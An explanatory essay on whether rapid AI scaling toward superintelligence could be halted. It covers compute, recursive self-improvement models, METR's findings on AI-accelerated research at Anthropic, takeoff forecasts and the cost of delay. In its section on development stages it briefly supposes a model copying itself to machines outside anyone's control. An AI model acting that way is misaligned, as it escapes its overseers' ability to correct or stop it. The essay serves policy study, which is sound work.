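# Can a Rapid Scaling Path to Superintelligence Be Halted Once It Has Begun?

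## What is being scaled, and what halting it would mean

The most capable artificial intelligence (AI) systems of the 2020s are all built in roughly the same way, by combining a general learning program with a very large body of data and as much computing power as the developer can afford. Scaling means enlarging these ingredients, or using them more efficiently, with the expectation of a more capable system. A few companies, mostly American or Chinese, work this way. Some of their leaders expect this method to produce superintelligence, which here means AI substantially better than the best humans at essentially all cognitive tasks.

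People disagree about whether anyone could stop this process partway, and whether anyone should. Some want it to continue for its benefits, some want governments to halt it by treaty, and some want to slow it without halting it. Others think competition between companies and between states makes a halt impossible. Much of the disagreement is about facts concerning chips, research and diplomacy. But a good part of it comes from vocabulary, because "stopping AI" can mean a few months' delay or a permanent ban, and a path that has "begun" may have barely started or be almost finished.

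### How developers build a model

A language model such as Anthropic's Claude or OpenAI's GPT starts out as a huge set of random numbers, called weights. During training, a program feeds the model a passage of text, has it guess the next word, and adjusts the weights slightly to make the actual word more likely. It repeats this over trillions of words. The model learns translation, arithmetic and coding without anyone programming them in, because they help it guess. The same procedure works on images or protein sequences, which is why the learning system counts as general. Developers then add post-training, in which the model practises answering questions or completing tasks and the program reinforces whatever worked.

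Inference is the running of the finished model. The weights no longer change, and the developer can run thousands of copies at once. The weights are also just a file. A model with a trillion of them, at two bytes each, takes up two terabytes, which fits on a portable drive, and whoever copies the file has the model without having paid for the training. (Running it is harder. Merely holding those weights in working memory takes a couple of dozen specialised chips.)

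Training and inference both use AI chips, processors that do many multiplications and additions at once. The unit of work is the FLOP, a single arithmetic operation. A top chip of the early 2020s performs about 10^15 of them per second. A training run of 10^26 FLOP would occupy 100,000 such chips for about twelve days at full speed, or about a month at a more realistic 40 percent of full speed. An installation of that size needs its own power supply and is hard to hide. Partly for this reason, *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (Barnett, Scher and Abecassis, 2025) treats computing power, or compute, as the main point at which an authority could intervene.

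Compute is only one of three inputs. Data is another, and it no longer means only text from the internet. Toner, Beers and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Builds AI*, a report on an expert workshop, describe a company employee who used internal AI tools to generate around a thousand practice environments for training future models. The third input is algorithms, the methods that determine how much capability a developer gets from a given amount of compute. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, treats capability as training compute multiplied by the "compute multipliers" that better methods supply. As a hypothetical example, if a company's compute grows fourfold in a year and its new methods make each FLOP worth three of last year's, its effective compute grows twelvefold, and it would still grow threefold if the company's chips were frozen.

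This asymmetry recurs in nearly every argument about stopping. In *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety* (2026), the philosopher Joe Carlsmith, who works at Anthropic but writes here for himself, points out that an authority can watch chips far more easily than ideas. As a result, he argues, any compute that escapes a restriction becomes more powerful as methods improve.

### Scaling laws and superintelligence

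Developers pay for larger training runs because the returns have followed a regular curve. A scaling law relates a model's average prediction error to the compute used to train it, usually as a power law in which error is proportional to C^−a, where C is compute and a is a small constant. Error here means the amount above a minimum that no model can get below, since text is partly unpredictable. If a is 0.05, ten times the compute multiplies the error by 10^−0.05, or about 0.89, a cut of 11 percent. Each further 11 percent cut takes ten times as much compute as the one before, so a hundred times the original compute brings the error to 0.79 of its original value. Halving the error takes 2^20 times the compute, roughly a millionfold increase.

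The scaling curve forecasts only prediction error. A small fall in error may come with a large change in a model's ability to break into a computer network, deceive an evaluator or run a research project, or with no change at all. A government that wanted to stop scaling just short of danger therefore could not use the curve to decide where to stop. It would have to test models directly or cap compute as a proxy for dangerous capabilities. A compute cap is easier to apply. Barnett and colleagues see no technological hurdle to defining compute thresholds, but think that capability thresholds, such as one for a model's ability to replicate itself, still need significant work.

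Superintelligence is no easier to measure. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a draft from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute in California, uses a definition close to the one above. *Article II*, the definitions clause of a draft treaty that accompanies the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, instead defines superintelligence by its consequences, as any AI whose cognitive performance is superhuman enough to plan and carry out the destruction of humanity. A system with superhuman skill only in biology and hacking might meet the treaty's definition but not the broader one. Nobody could safely test whether a system meets the treaty's definition, so the treaty legally presumes that any unauthorised development that breaks its limits is an attempt to build superintelligence.

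In the United States, an executive order of September 2026 rebranded AI as "Super Intelligence" across federal agencies, according to The News International's *Trump releases AI accord with tech executives, formally introduces 'super intelligence'* (2026). This bureaucratic use of the phrase implies nothing about the systems' ability.

### Four things people call stopping

| | What stops | What keeps running | When it ends |
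|---|---|---|---|
| Halt | All work that raises the capability of the most advanced AI | Possibly existing models, in ordinary use | Open |
| Temporary pause | The same work as in a halt | The same, plus safety research if the pause is to achieve anything | On a set date, or once a set condition holds |
| Pacing | Nothing outright; capability rises more slowly | Training, research and use, within limits on speed | Whenever the limits no longer seem necessary |
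| Permanent ban | Development of a named kind of AI, such as superintelligence | Everything below the line, perhaps including new models | Never, by design |

The labels given to proposals do not always match what they would do. In late 2025 tens of thousands of people signed a statement calling for a prohibition on superintelligence until there was broad scientific consensus on going ahead, which makes it a conditional pause on one kind of AI. *A Narrow Path*, a plan that Barnett and colleagues include in their comparison, would prevent superintelligence for two decades, so it is also a pause. The draft *International Agreement* is closer to a true halt, since it would stop dangerous advances in capability while leaving current, safe systems in use.

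A pause takes more to set up than a halt. Carlsmith distinguishes "red-lighting", which stops further progress, from "green-lighting", which approves further steps once they are safe enough. Red-lighting requires inspectors, while green-lighting also requires a safety research programme that continues during the pause and a body that can judge its results. Carlsmith thinks this would be difficult to arrange among several countries without sharing algorithms and other secrets. It is possible to start with red-lighting alone, but if it fails to stop all progress, the question of how to proceed safely will return sooner than planned.

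Unlike the rest, pacing lets development continue. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, called for slower capability gains and added that "progress will still seem fast". His follow-up, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), rejects stopping or pausing as "both infeasible and undesirable". Citing Amodei in favour of a halt therefore misreads him, as does treating his objections to a halt as objections to any restraint.

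In the table, a halt can leave existing models in use. This seems harmless when people use them to draft letters or write software, but the models can also be used for AI research. If they already do a large share of that research, much of the development that the halt was supposed to stop may continue through ordinary inference.

### Four stages of a path that has begun

The power needed to halt scaling therefore depends on how far it has gone. Distinguishing four stages is useful because people who think a halt is feasible may have the first in mind, while their opponents are thinking of the last.

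**Stage 1: humans do most AI research.** The developer needs large clusters of chips and a staff of specialists, and no existing model is dangerous enough to require recall. Limits on training would achieve most of a halt. An authority could cap the size of training runs, inspect the large data centres and leave finished models alone. Over time, it would also have to address improvements in algorithms.

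**Stage 2: AI does most of the research.** Toner and colleagues divide the work roughly between research scientists, who form hypotheses, design experiments and allocate compute, and research engineers, who write the code, keep experiments running and assemble datasets. AI was at first most useful for the engineering. As it takes over more of both roles, more of the research is done by running trained models, which a limit on training doesn't restrict. Copies of a model can look for better algorithms in a data centre that seems from outside to be serving customers. A halt at this stage therefore also requires limits on how chips and models are used. Barnett and colleagues list ways to classify what chips are doing, and rules that would forbid using models to accelerate AI research. People inside the company may also find the work harder to follow, because, as the workshop report warns, automated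 research would probably produce fewer outputs that humans can read and leave less time to read them. This stage ends in recursive self-improvement, in which an AI system designs and develops its own successor. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, from June 2026, described this as "not there yet".

**In stage 3, a dangerous model exists inside its developer.** This can happen before stage 2 is complete, or even before it begins, since a model might be very good at cyberattacks and mediocre at research. A ban on training comes too late for that model, but its owner can still delete it or decline to run it, so control over inference and security against theft become the important safeguards. Theft matters more than at any earlier stage because an intruder who copies the weights gets the finished model and avoids the training limits. Outsiders may not know that this stage has begun, because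 companies often use new models internally before releasing them. Faster research would widen the gap between what companies have and what the public can see.

**Stage 4: copies run outside anyone's control.** A thief may have taken the weights, a developer may have published them, or the model may have copied itself to other machines. Stopping then means recovering every copy or denying the remaining ones the chips they need. One missed file is enough to start again. Barnett and colleagues would prefer to exempt consumer computers from monitoring, but not if sufficiently advanced models have spread, and they concede that regulating dangerous AI after deployment "may not be possible at all". They also rate the technology needed at later stages as less ready. Securing weights needs significant effort, while restrictions on consumer computing lack even a functional prototype.

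At the end of 2026 the evidence points to late stage 1, with at least one company partway to stage 2. In September Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposed that companies disclose how much of their AI research is done by AI. Anthropic rated Claude as the lead on 26 percent of its own AI research, according to EconoTimes' *Claude Rated "Lead" for 26% of Anthropic R&D Work; None Fully Autonomous* (2026). Hours worked suggest more progress: Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues (2026), in *How employment is changing at Anthropic*, report that by August interactive AI agents worked six times as many hours as employees. But hours are a looser measure, because the count covers the whole company and an agent's hour may not be worth a researcher's.

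The newest outside evidence is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR, an independent evaluator with access to internal data, estimated that Anthropic was improving its models at about twice the earlier pace and tentatively credited AI with most of the current acceleration. The estimate is uncertain. Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026) reports that it drops to 1.4 times when the comparison includes other companies' models, and Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that the evaluators found most informative. In early November, Anthropic stated in a securities filing that it "may imminently meet" its own threshold for AI-accelerated progress. That threshold is roughly a doubling of the earlier pace that AI plausibly explains. Cotra, who works at METR but took no part in the assessment, reads its findings as a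 sign that Anthropic has already crossed the threshold.

Whether any company has reached stage 3 is harder to establish. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agrees with Anthropic that the models the company had on 15 July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but finds it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold for automated research. METR's judgement does not cover models from later in the year, and outsiders still depend largely on what developers choose to disclose about those.

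## Whether scaling would lead to superintelligence quickly

The time available to arrange a halt depends on how quickly AI progresses from stage 2, when it does most of the research, to superintelligence. Forecasts range from a few months to several decades, and the shortest ones rely on an argument that predates the AI industry.

### From Good's machine to automated research

In *Speculations on perceptrons and other automata* (1959), the statistician I. J. Good imagined people using a good enough machine to design a better one. He thought an "explosion" would then occur, and that it might end in Utopia or in the extermination of the human race. His better-known paper, *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965), defines an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses any human at every intellectual activity. Good reasoned that because designing machines is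 an intellectual activity, such a machine could design better machines than people can, and its successors could do the same again.

Good's argument leaves out speed. Suppose the first machine needs a year to design a successor 10 percent better than itself, and the successor needs two years for the next 10 percent. Every step of the argument holds for these machines, but there is no intelligence explosion. In *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, later treated the problem as one of returns on investment. He asked how fast a system's intelligence grows when the system keeps reinvesting it in becoming smarter.

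Current versions of the argument start with AI that can do all the work of an AI researcher, a more modest starting point than Good's machine. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) assumes that such a system exists and examines whether better software alone could keep progress accelerating with a fixed number of chips. Software here means everything except the hardware, including training methods, data and the tools around a model. Fixing the number of chips is meant to address sceptics' long-standing reply to Good that new chips take years to design and manufacture, since a better training method doesn't have to be manufactured.

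The labour supply in this scenario is enormous. Training a model takes far more compute than running one copy of it, so a company that has just finished training can use the same chips to run many copies. Forethought estimated in 2025 that the chips behind a leading model could run hundreds of thousands of copies, and expected millions within a few years. But each copy may do less work than a human researcher. If an early system had to compute for thousands of seconds to match one second of an expert's thought, ten million copies would do the work of only a few thousand people.

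By 2026, there was data to inform the argument. *Automating AI Research* (Clark, 2026), by Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark, compiles results from many separate tests of coding and research skill. Clark grants that each test has flaws, but he relies on the overall trend. He thinks that trend could lead to models that come up with new research directions as well as refine what people already know.

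### When the loop speeds up

Whether automated research keeps accelerating or slows down depends on which of two effects is stronger. Better software means more research gets done each month, but the easy discoveries get made first, so each further improvement takes more research.

Let S be software quality, measured so that doubling S doubles the research a fixed stock of chips can do. Let E be cumulative research effort, and suppose that S is proportional to E^r. Then r is the number of times S doubles each time E doubles.

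To double S, researchers have to multiply E by 2^(1/r). Every doubling of S therefore takes 2^(1/r) times as much new effort as the doubling before it. But AI supplies the effort, and after each doubling there is twice as much of it per month. Dividing the extra work by the extra speed gives the length of each doubling relative to the last:

2^(1/r) / 2 = 2^(1/r − 1)

If r is above 1, this ratio is below 1 and progress accelerates. If r is below 1, progress slows. The table assumes that the first doubling takes three months.

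| r | Length of each doubling relative to the last | Successive doublings, in months | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.71 | 3, 2.1, 1.5, 1.1 ... | The whole series adds up to about 10 months |
| 1 | 1 | 3, 3, 3, 3 ... | A sixteenfold gain every year |
| 0.5 | 2 | 3, 6, 12, 24 ... | Four doublings take 45 months |

The first row is the sum of a geometric series, 3 / (1 − 0.71), or a little over ten months. Taken literally, it means infinitely many doublings in under a year, which is impossible. Progress would eventually reach physical limits on what a chip can do, and r would fall as it approached them. Nobody knows how far away those limits are. Ten doublings, a thousandfold gain, would be complete just before the end of the tenth month.

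Software could still improve quickly if r is below 1. Forethought considers a case where r is 0.7 and the first doubling takes one month. Each doubling takes about 35 percent longer than the one before, yet software still improves roughly thirtyfold in a bit under a year. That may be close to how much leading systems improved each year in the mid-2020s from software and hardware combined, but here the improvement would start from AI that could already do all AI research.

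### What r is

In principle, r can be estimated before AI takes over the research by comparing how fast software has improved with how fast the number of researchers has grown. If efficiency doubled fourteen times while cumulative effort doubled ten times, r would be 1.4. The research group Epoch AI estimated r this way for several fields, and Forethought collects the results. For image recognition, the closest of these fields to modern AI, the median is 1.4, with a 5th-to-95th percentile range of 0.8 to 2.4. The central estimates for the other fields are 0.8 for computer chess, 1.1 for linear programming, 1.6 for the data efficiency of reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward), and 3.5 for programs that solve logic puzzles. For language models, only a preliminary internal analysis was done, and it suggested a value at least as high as for image recognition.

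Most of these values of r are above 1, but the range for image recognition is wide enough to imply very different rates of progress. If the first doubling takes three months, the whole series of doublings would finish in nine months at an r of 2.4 and in about seventeen months at 1.4. At 0.8, each doubling would take 19 percent longer than the last.

The data are also sparse. Epoch AI's *Do the Returns to Software R&D Point Towards a Singularity?* points out that few fields have frequent measurements of software progress. Headcount is a rough proxy for research effort, since a field that doubles its staff may be hiring weaker people or buying more computers at the same time. *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, finds a substantial probability that r exceeds 1 for language models but describes the usual models as misspecified.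 It proposes controlled experiments on how much progress extra research labour produces, which would provide far better evidence than reanalysing the same few historical records.

Forethought's researchers have nevertheless used the model to make a forecast. *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* runs the model many times, drawing the unknown quantities at random from ranges the researchers consider plausible. About 60 percent of runs fit at least three years of progress at the earlier pace into one year, and about 20 percent fit at least ten. However, one of the inputs is a 60 percent chance that progress accelerates at all, and a reader on LessWrong objected that half the inputs to one estimate came from asking five employees of AI companies to guess. The percentages are best read as a careful statement of what the researchers believe.

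### Experiments and other bottlenecks

Research requires experiments as well as thought, and the equation above leaves the experiments out. To test an idea for a better training method, a researcher has to train models with and without it, which takes chips. If the number of chips is fixed, a million automated researchers must share the same capacity for experiments that a thousand people shared before.

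Economists often model research output as proportional to the square root of labour times the square root of experimental compute. Doubling S then doubles the labour but multiplies research output by only 2^0.5, about 1.41. Each doubling takes 2^(1/r − 0.5) times as long as the last, so progress accelerates only if r exceeds 2, instead of 1. With the image-recognition estimate of 1.4, each doubling would take 16 percent longer than the one before. The same estimate of r therefore implies an explosion if experiments don't matter much, and a gradual slowdown if they matter as much as labour.

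A good reply is that better software also reduces the compute needed for experiments. If a new method halves the compute needed to train a test model, the same chips can run twice as many tests, and the threshold drops back towards 1. Forethought thinks such workarounds could plausibly keep progress accelerating, even though training each new generation of models may take months. The reply is weaker if important methods work only at large scale, because researchers could not find them with small experiments.

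A square-root relationship slows progress without capping it. A hard cap appears when some part of the work cannot go any faster. Suppose a research project takes 100 days, with 80 spent writing code and analysing results, which AI can speed up, and 20 spent waiting for a long training run and for decisions that only people can make. If AI does its part 100 times faster, the 80 days shrink to 0.8 and the project takes 20.8 days, a speed-up of 4.8 times. Even infinitely fast AI would make the project only 5 times faster unless the company also shortened the other 20 days.

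People who expect an explosion think those days will shrink too, because AI keeps taking over tasks that seemed to require humans. Sceptics think the last tasks left will be the hardest. Both sides can cite Anthropic's account of recursive self-improvement, which gives figures for the company's coding in the second quarter of 2026. Thomas Kwa, a METR researcher giving his own opinion, examined what those figures imply about research. Readers of his analysis pointed out that if coding used to take half of everyone's time, and every project needs coding and other work in fixed proportions, then the amount of code could at most double, even if coding took no time. A larger rise would mean either that staff have found ways to substitute code for other work or that much of the extra code has little value. One reader described a case between these two. With AI, the reader's team tested more product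 ideas and each test cost less, but the team found good ideas about as often as before. Not all of Kwa's colleagues at METR share his assumptions, and the debate shows how hard it is to infer the pace of research from the volume of code.

### Judgement

Choosing which idea to test is the part of research where AI's progress is least clear. Post-training has worked well for coding and mathematics because a program can quickly check each answer, but no such check exists for whether a research direction is worth a year of work.

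METR has tried to measure the difference. Its best-known chart, the "time horizon", rates a model by how long people need for the tasks it can complete. That length had been doubling about every four months. For a November update, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues added much longer tasks and more open-ended ones (*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, 2026). According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), some abilities continued to grow exponentially. But METR's staff found none of the models' designs for new AI evaluations useful, and the models were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

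METR found a similar pattern in an earlier trial of Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model. The model rediscovered four of the five key insights for an unpublished machine-learning problem, while its predecessor, Claude Opus 4.6, rediscovered two. An experienced engineer would have needed several days to a week to find and test those insights. But a published summary of METR's findings also lists several faults. The model judged the quality of ideas poorly, tested hypotheses too little, and drew overconfident conclusions. A company can tolerate these faults for a while, because its human researchers can pick the good ideas from a large number of candidates. The time they spend doing this would then correspond to the 20 days in the example above.

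Sceptics can also cite data on how AI companies use their own models. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares published forecasts with data from OpenAI and Google on the tasks that their staff give to AI. Extrapolations from benchmark scores put the length of task that AI completes successfully 80 percent of the time at 33 times OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times Google's. The original AI 2027 scenario, a widely read forecast of rapid takeoff, exceeds both internal figures by a factor of more than 110. OpenAI's figure also grew much more slowly from June to October than the forecasts had implied. These data are strong evidence against treating task lengths from benchmarks as the length of real projects that AI can handle alone. They are weaker evidence about the speed of research, because a company can speed up a great deal by giving AI thousands of short tasks.

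### AI as a normal technology

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor reject the idea of a sudden explosion. Their essay *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) compares AI to electricity and the internet, which changed the world over decades. They distinguish between inventing new methods, building useful products and adopting those products, each of which has its own speed limit. Factories gained little from electric motors until their owners had redesigned buildings, workflows and jobs around them, which took a generation. A hospital or bank will not hand over important decisions to a system until it has seen the system work, and it takes time to observe the results with real patients or loans. On this view, AI could change the practice of medicine and law slowly even if a model aced every exam in both fields.

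The argument extends to superintelligence because much of the knowledge needed to run a company or win a war comes from trying things in the world, and an AI can't get it by thinking faster. Newsroom America reports that Kapoor was not surprised by models' poor results on METR's open-ended tasks and that he welcomed the move towards more creative tests.

The analogy is weakest for the AI industry itself. An AI company is the first user of the technology it builds, its staff understand that technology, and it doesn't need a regulator's approval to change how they write code. The delays that slow adoption in hospitals barely apply there. Sales outside the industry have also grown faster than the analogy would suggest. Todd's *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* puts the combined revenue growth of leading companies, excluding Google's Gemini, at 3.2 times in 2024, 4.7 times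 in 2025 and an annualised 8 times early in 2026. Part of that acceleration reflects the growing share of the total that comes from Anthropic, the fastest-growing of them. Narayanan and Kapoor could therefore be right about the economy as a whole but wrong about AI companies.

### What METR found at Anthropic

METR's assessment of Anthropic is the most direct evidence of what happens inside an AI company. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that the equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff worked at the company from 12 August to 29 October. They interviewed around fifteen employees and reviewed internal data on test scores, training compute, headcount and AI use. METR took no payment, though Anthropic let it use its models for free, mostly for data analysis. The evaluators did not have unrestricted access to internal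 systems or unreleased models.

The main measurement uses Anthropic's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many tests into a single scale. METR found that Anthropic's scores have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did between March 2024 and October 2025, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses of the data gave ratios from 1.1 to 2.9. Overall, METR would not be surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3, both outside that confidence interval.

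The lower figure of 1.4 times, for models from all developers together, has two possible explanations. Anthropic's older scores may have been too low, which would exaggerate its later gains. Or Anthropic may tune its models less closely to the tests than its competitors do, so that its scores are more accurate. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, discusses another possibility, which one could argue from public models alone, that Anthropic made a single jump with Mythos and otherwise kept its old pace. Such a jump might not recur, whereas a steeper slope may keep getting steeper. Mowshowitz thinks the newest internal models count against a single jump, because including them raises the estimate from about 1.7 to about 1.9.

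Outsiders can examine METR's claim that progress sped up, but they have to take its explanation, that AI caused the acceleration, largely on trust. METR is confident that faster growth in training compute is not the cause. It guesses that AI accounts for perhaps 80 percent of the current acceleration, with other factors more important in late 2025. But Anthropic redacted METR's reasons for crediting AI and its analysis of several possible bottlenecks. Anthropic said the redactions were "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers", which is a legitimate worry. METR was still able to publish its main conclusions and disclose where they depended on hidden evidence. METR also cautions that much of this evidence had more than one plausible interpretation.

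Anthropic's public statements have been more cautious than its private figures. In August, its public risk report described the speed-up from AI as "not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that in the private version, Anthropic gave a central estimate just below two and considered it plausible that the true figure was higher. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the indicators in that version. The difference between 1.97 and 2 is not statistically meaningful, but readers of the public report could easily have pictured a much smaller speed-up.

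Staff estimates are even less reliable. Anthropic employees informally estimated the gain from their internal models at about twelvefold. METR had criticized an earlier staff survey in its review of Anthropic's February risk report (2026), citing the small sample, the coarse questions and framing, and a missing answer that Anthropic had counted as a "no". METR's past research also showed that people find it hard to judge how much AI speeds them up.

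### From a doubling to a forecast

Cotra estimates that doubling overall progress requires much more than double the research labour. If compute and better methods each contributed half of past growth in capability, and compute keeps its old pace, methods must advance three times as fast for the total to double. If methods contributed two thirds, they must advance 2.5 times as fast. Cotra uses a range of two to three times to allow for uncertainty about AI's share. Under the square-root model, research labour must rise by the square of this speed-up, or four to nine times. Discoveries also get harder as the easy ones run out, which brings her rough estimate for today to about ten times. She compares this to a bubble in which researchers live through ten days for every day outside.

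She writes that if that compounds, what she calls a naive extrapolation reaches superintelligence within a year. Her calculation assumes the square-root model and then finds the labour gain that fits METR's result, so it isn't independent evidence for the model. The twelvefold figure from staff agrees with her calculation, but it is weak support for the reasons METR gave.

In *Updates from METR report*, Tom Davidson (2026), a researcher at Forethought, divides the loop into three links: more capable models supply more research labour, more labour produces more research, and more research produces more capable models. METR's result makes the first link look much stronger than he had thought, since two years' worth of progress on the index seems to have brought a very large gain in labour. He changes his mind only slightly about the second. Progress doubled while compute growth stayed the same,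 which counts against the most extreme view, that extra labour is nearly useless without extra chips, but doesn't test the more plausible view that compute caps the speed-up at several times the present pace. The third link looks a bit stronger. Davidson concludes that an explosion has become more likely but is "far from inevitable". In an earlier version of the post, he estimated that fully automated research would make progress two to three times faster even without an explosion.

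Forecasters at the AI Futures Project, the group behind AI 2027, reacted more strongly. Their AI Futures Model estimates how much effective compute each milestone requires and when companies will reach it. The first milestone is an "automated coder", an AI so useful that the leading company would rather lose all its human software engineers than give up AI for coding. The model previously used METR's time horizons to locate this milestone. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, call that a huge weakness because nobody knows which horizon would be long enough. They prefer to extrapolate the coding speed-up minus one. If AI makes programmers three times as fast, this number is two. When it doubles to four, programmers are five times as fast.

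METR's findings three months after that update imply a 1.7-fold acceleration due to AI, according to *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026). Even the most aggressive version of the group's August forecast had given less than a 4 percent chance of an acceleration that large by November. In the simulated futures that match the new figure, the median date for a "superhuman AI researcher", which would make a company's human researchers unnecessary, is February 2027. The date moves later if the simulations must also match a lower estimate for May 2026. Simpler extrapolations give dates from July 2027 to the middle of 2028. The forecasters all now expect the milestone in 2027 if nobody deliberately slows development, and they put the chance of AI that can automate all white-collar work before 2028 at 35 to 65 percent.

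The agreement between these methods is weaker evidence than it seems, because most of them draw on METR's estimate or on Anthropic's data about itself. Filtering also relies on the few simulations to which the model had assigned very low probability, just after the model has failed. Lifland and colleagues describe their analysis of what went wrong as highly preliminary. Their forecast is a serious warning about 2027, but it would not hold if the acceleration at Anthropic turned out to be 1.3 times and mostly due to people.

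The later steps are even more uncertain. AI 2027's *Takeoff Forecast*, an older model from the same group, estimated how long human researchers would need for each step using software alone, then divided that time by how much AI would speed up the work. For the last step, from an AI vastly better than any human at AI research to full superintelligence, it estimated 95 years of human work. At 250 times human speed, that work would take less than five months. But the 80 percent interval ran from 2.4 years of human work to a million. Even at 2,000 times human speed, the highest rate in the forecast, a million years of work would take 500 years.

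### How much warning each view allows

If AI takes over all AI research, r is 2, and the first doubling takes three months, software would be less than six times better after half a year. A cautious government might still be debating whether anything unusual had happened. Nearly all the remaining improvement would come in the next four months. METR needed eleven weeks inside Anthropic to measure its acceleration, while the second doubling in this scenario would take only nine. A government would therefore have to agree beforehand on the measurement that triggers a halt and have inspectors in place to take it, because it would not have time to investigate first and negotiate afterwards.

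If r is close to 1, the pace stays high but steady, and quarterly inspections would catch each doubling as it happened. If r is below 1, each doubling takes longer than the last, although a fast start could still produce dangerous models within the first year. If a hard bottleneck caps the speed-up at five times, ten years of ordinary progress would take two. That would leave time for emergency laws and perhaps a treaty, if someone notices the change early. The first signs would probably be in the companies' own records.

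Narayanan and Kapoor's view allows the most time. If powerful AI spreads over decades, governments can watch for accidents and misuse in ordinary settings and respond as they did with cars and medicines, long before any system could threaten everyone. But if research sped up inside a few companies, a government that waited for accidents or misuse could let the ten months pass without seeing any.

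## The case for continuing: the expected benefits and the cost of delay

If superintelligence arrives within a year or two, its benefits could begin soon afterward. People who oppose a halt for this reason often agree that AI is dangerous, but they argue that waiting would also lead to deaths from diseases that a more capable AI might have cured.

### What continuing could bring

*Machines of Loving Grace* (Amodei, 2024) is the best-known optimistic forecast from inside the industry. Amodei imagines millions of copies of a model that is smarter than a Nobel laureate in most fields and works 10 to 100 times faster than a person. He doesn't expect them to transform the world immediately, because cells take time to grow, trials need patients, and some necessary data don't exist yet. He therefore asks how much extra intelligence would help in each field, given such limits.

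Amodei thinks AI would help biology a great deal. He estimates that about one major discovery a year drives more than half of all progress in the field, often a new tool for measuring or altering living things. Scientists had known since the 1980s about the bacterial immune system behind CRISPR, but took another 25 years to see that they could use it to edit genes. Amodei infers that scientists could make hundreds more such discoveries by spotting similar connections. If AI made major discoveries ten times as often, 50 to 100 years of progress would fit into 5 to 10. He is very sceptical of a century's progress in one year, because some experiments have to follow others. He expects clinical trials to get shorter, since many are long only because the drugs barely work.

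The results Amodei has in mind include the end of most cancer, the prevention of Alzheimer's disease and a lifespan of about 150 years. His "dream scenario" for poor countries is economic growth of 20 percent a year. He is less confident about politics, and sees no strong reason to think that AI will favour democracy or peace. In his September 2026 essay, he adds a personal reason for urgency. His father died of a disease that became curable a few years later.

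Amodei calls his forecasts guesses, and he runs a company that sells the technology. The tenfold figure is the most doubtful, because it assumes that progress in biology is limited mainly by a lack of talent. CRISPR fits that assumption, but it was chosen in hindsight, and nobody keeps a comparable list of brilliant ideas that failed in patients.

Forecasts of economic growth differ even more. The economists Charles Jones and Christopher Tonetti extend the bottleneck argument from AI research to the whole economy, which they treat as a chain limited by its "weak links". Coey (2026), in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, reports that they project output only about 4 percent higher by 2040. In their fastest scenario, growth reaches 13 percent a year by then, according to *Weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026), a blog post whose author expects at least 30 percent.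 Jones still thinks AI will probably be the most transformative technology of the modern era, according to *Growth effects of AI modest for a decade or two at least* (2026). But if he is right about the timing, a halt of a year or two would sacrifice little growth, and the case against it depends mostly on medicine.

### The promise as a motive

The expectation of these benefits affects what people do now, whether or not it proves correct. *Close the Gates* (Aguirre, 2024) cites a Goldman Sachs report that companies would spend more than a trillion dollars on AI infrastructure within a few years, over three times the cost of the Apollo programme in current dollars. Investors who have paid for a data centre recover their money only if customers keep buying the services it runs. A halt would put that money at risk, so investors have a reason to resist one even if they give no thought to benefits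 such as treating cancer.

Governments have their own reasons to continue. Amodei suggests that AI-driven medicine could ease the funding problems of Social Security and Medicare by keeping people healthy enough to work longer. He also wants a coalition of democracies to gain a lead in AI, use it for military superiority, and share the benefits with countries that support the coalition. A government that accepted this plan would find it hard to give up the medical benefits of AI without also losing the military advantage.

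Researchers' motives are often more like the one in Amodei's story about his father. Someone who believes that each month of work brings a cure closer will find it hard to see stopping as the cautious choice. These motives don't show that a halt would be wrong, but anyone who orders one will have to overcome all of them at once.

### A break-even calculation

About 60 million people die each year out of 8.2 billion, or 0.73 percent. Suppose that a safe superintelligence would prevent all of these deaths, and that a one-year halt postpones it by a year. The halt then costs 60 million lives. Suppose also that researchers use the year to reduce the chance that superintelligence kills everyone. Each percentage point is worth 82 million lives on average, so the halt breaks even if it reduces the risk by 60/82, or 0.73 points. A fall from 10 to 9 percent would come out 22 million lives ahead. A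 fall from 10 to 9.5 percent would save 41 million and lose 60 million. (Strictly, the 60 million should be multiplied by the chance that the launch goes well.)

A gradual rollout doesn't change the figure much. If cures spread over twenty years, a one-year delay moves the whole schedule back by a year, and the total loss is still about one year of preventable deaths. The figure depends more on how many deaths AI would eventually prevent and whose lives count.

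| Assumption | Fall in extinction risk needed to justify a year's delay, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| AI would prevent all deaths | 0.73 |
| AI would prevent half of them | 0.37 |
| AI would prevent a tenth of them | 0.07 |
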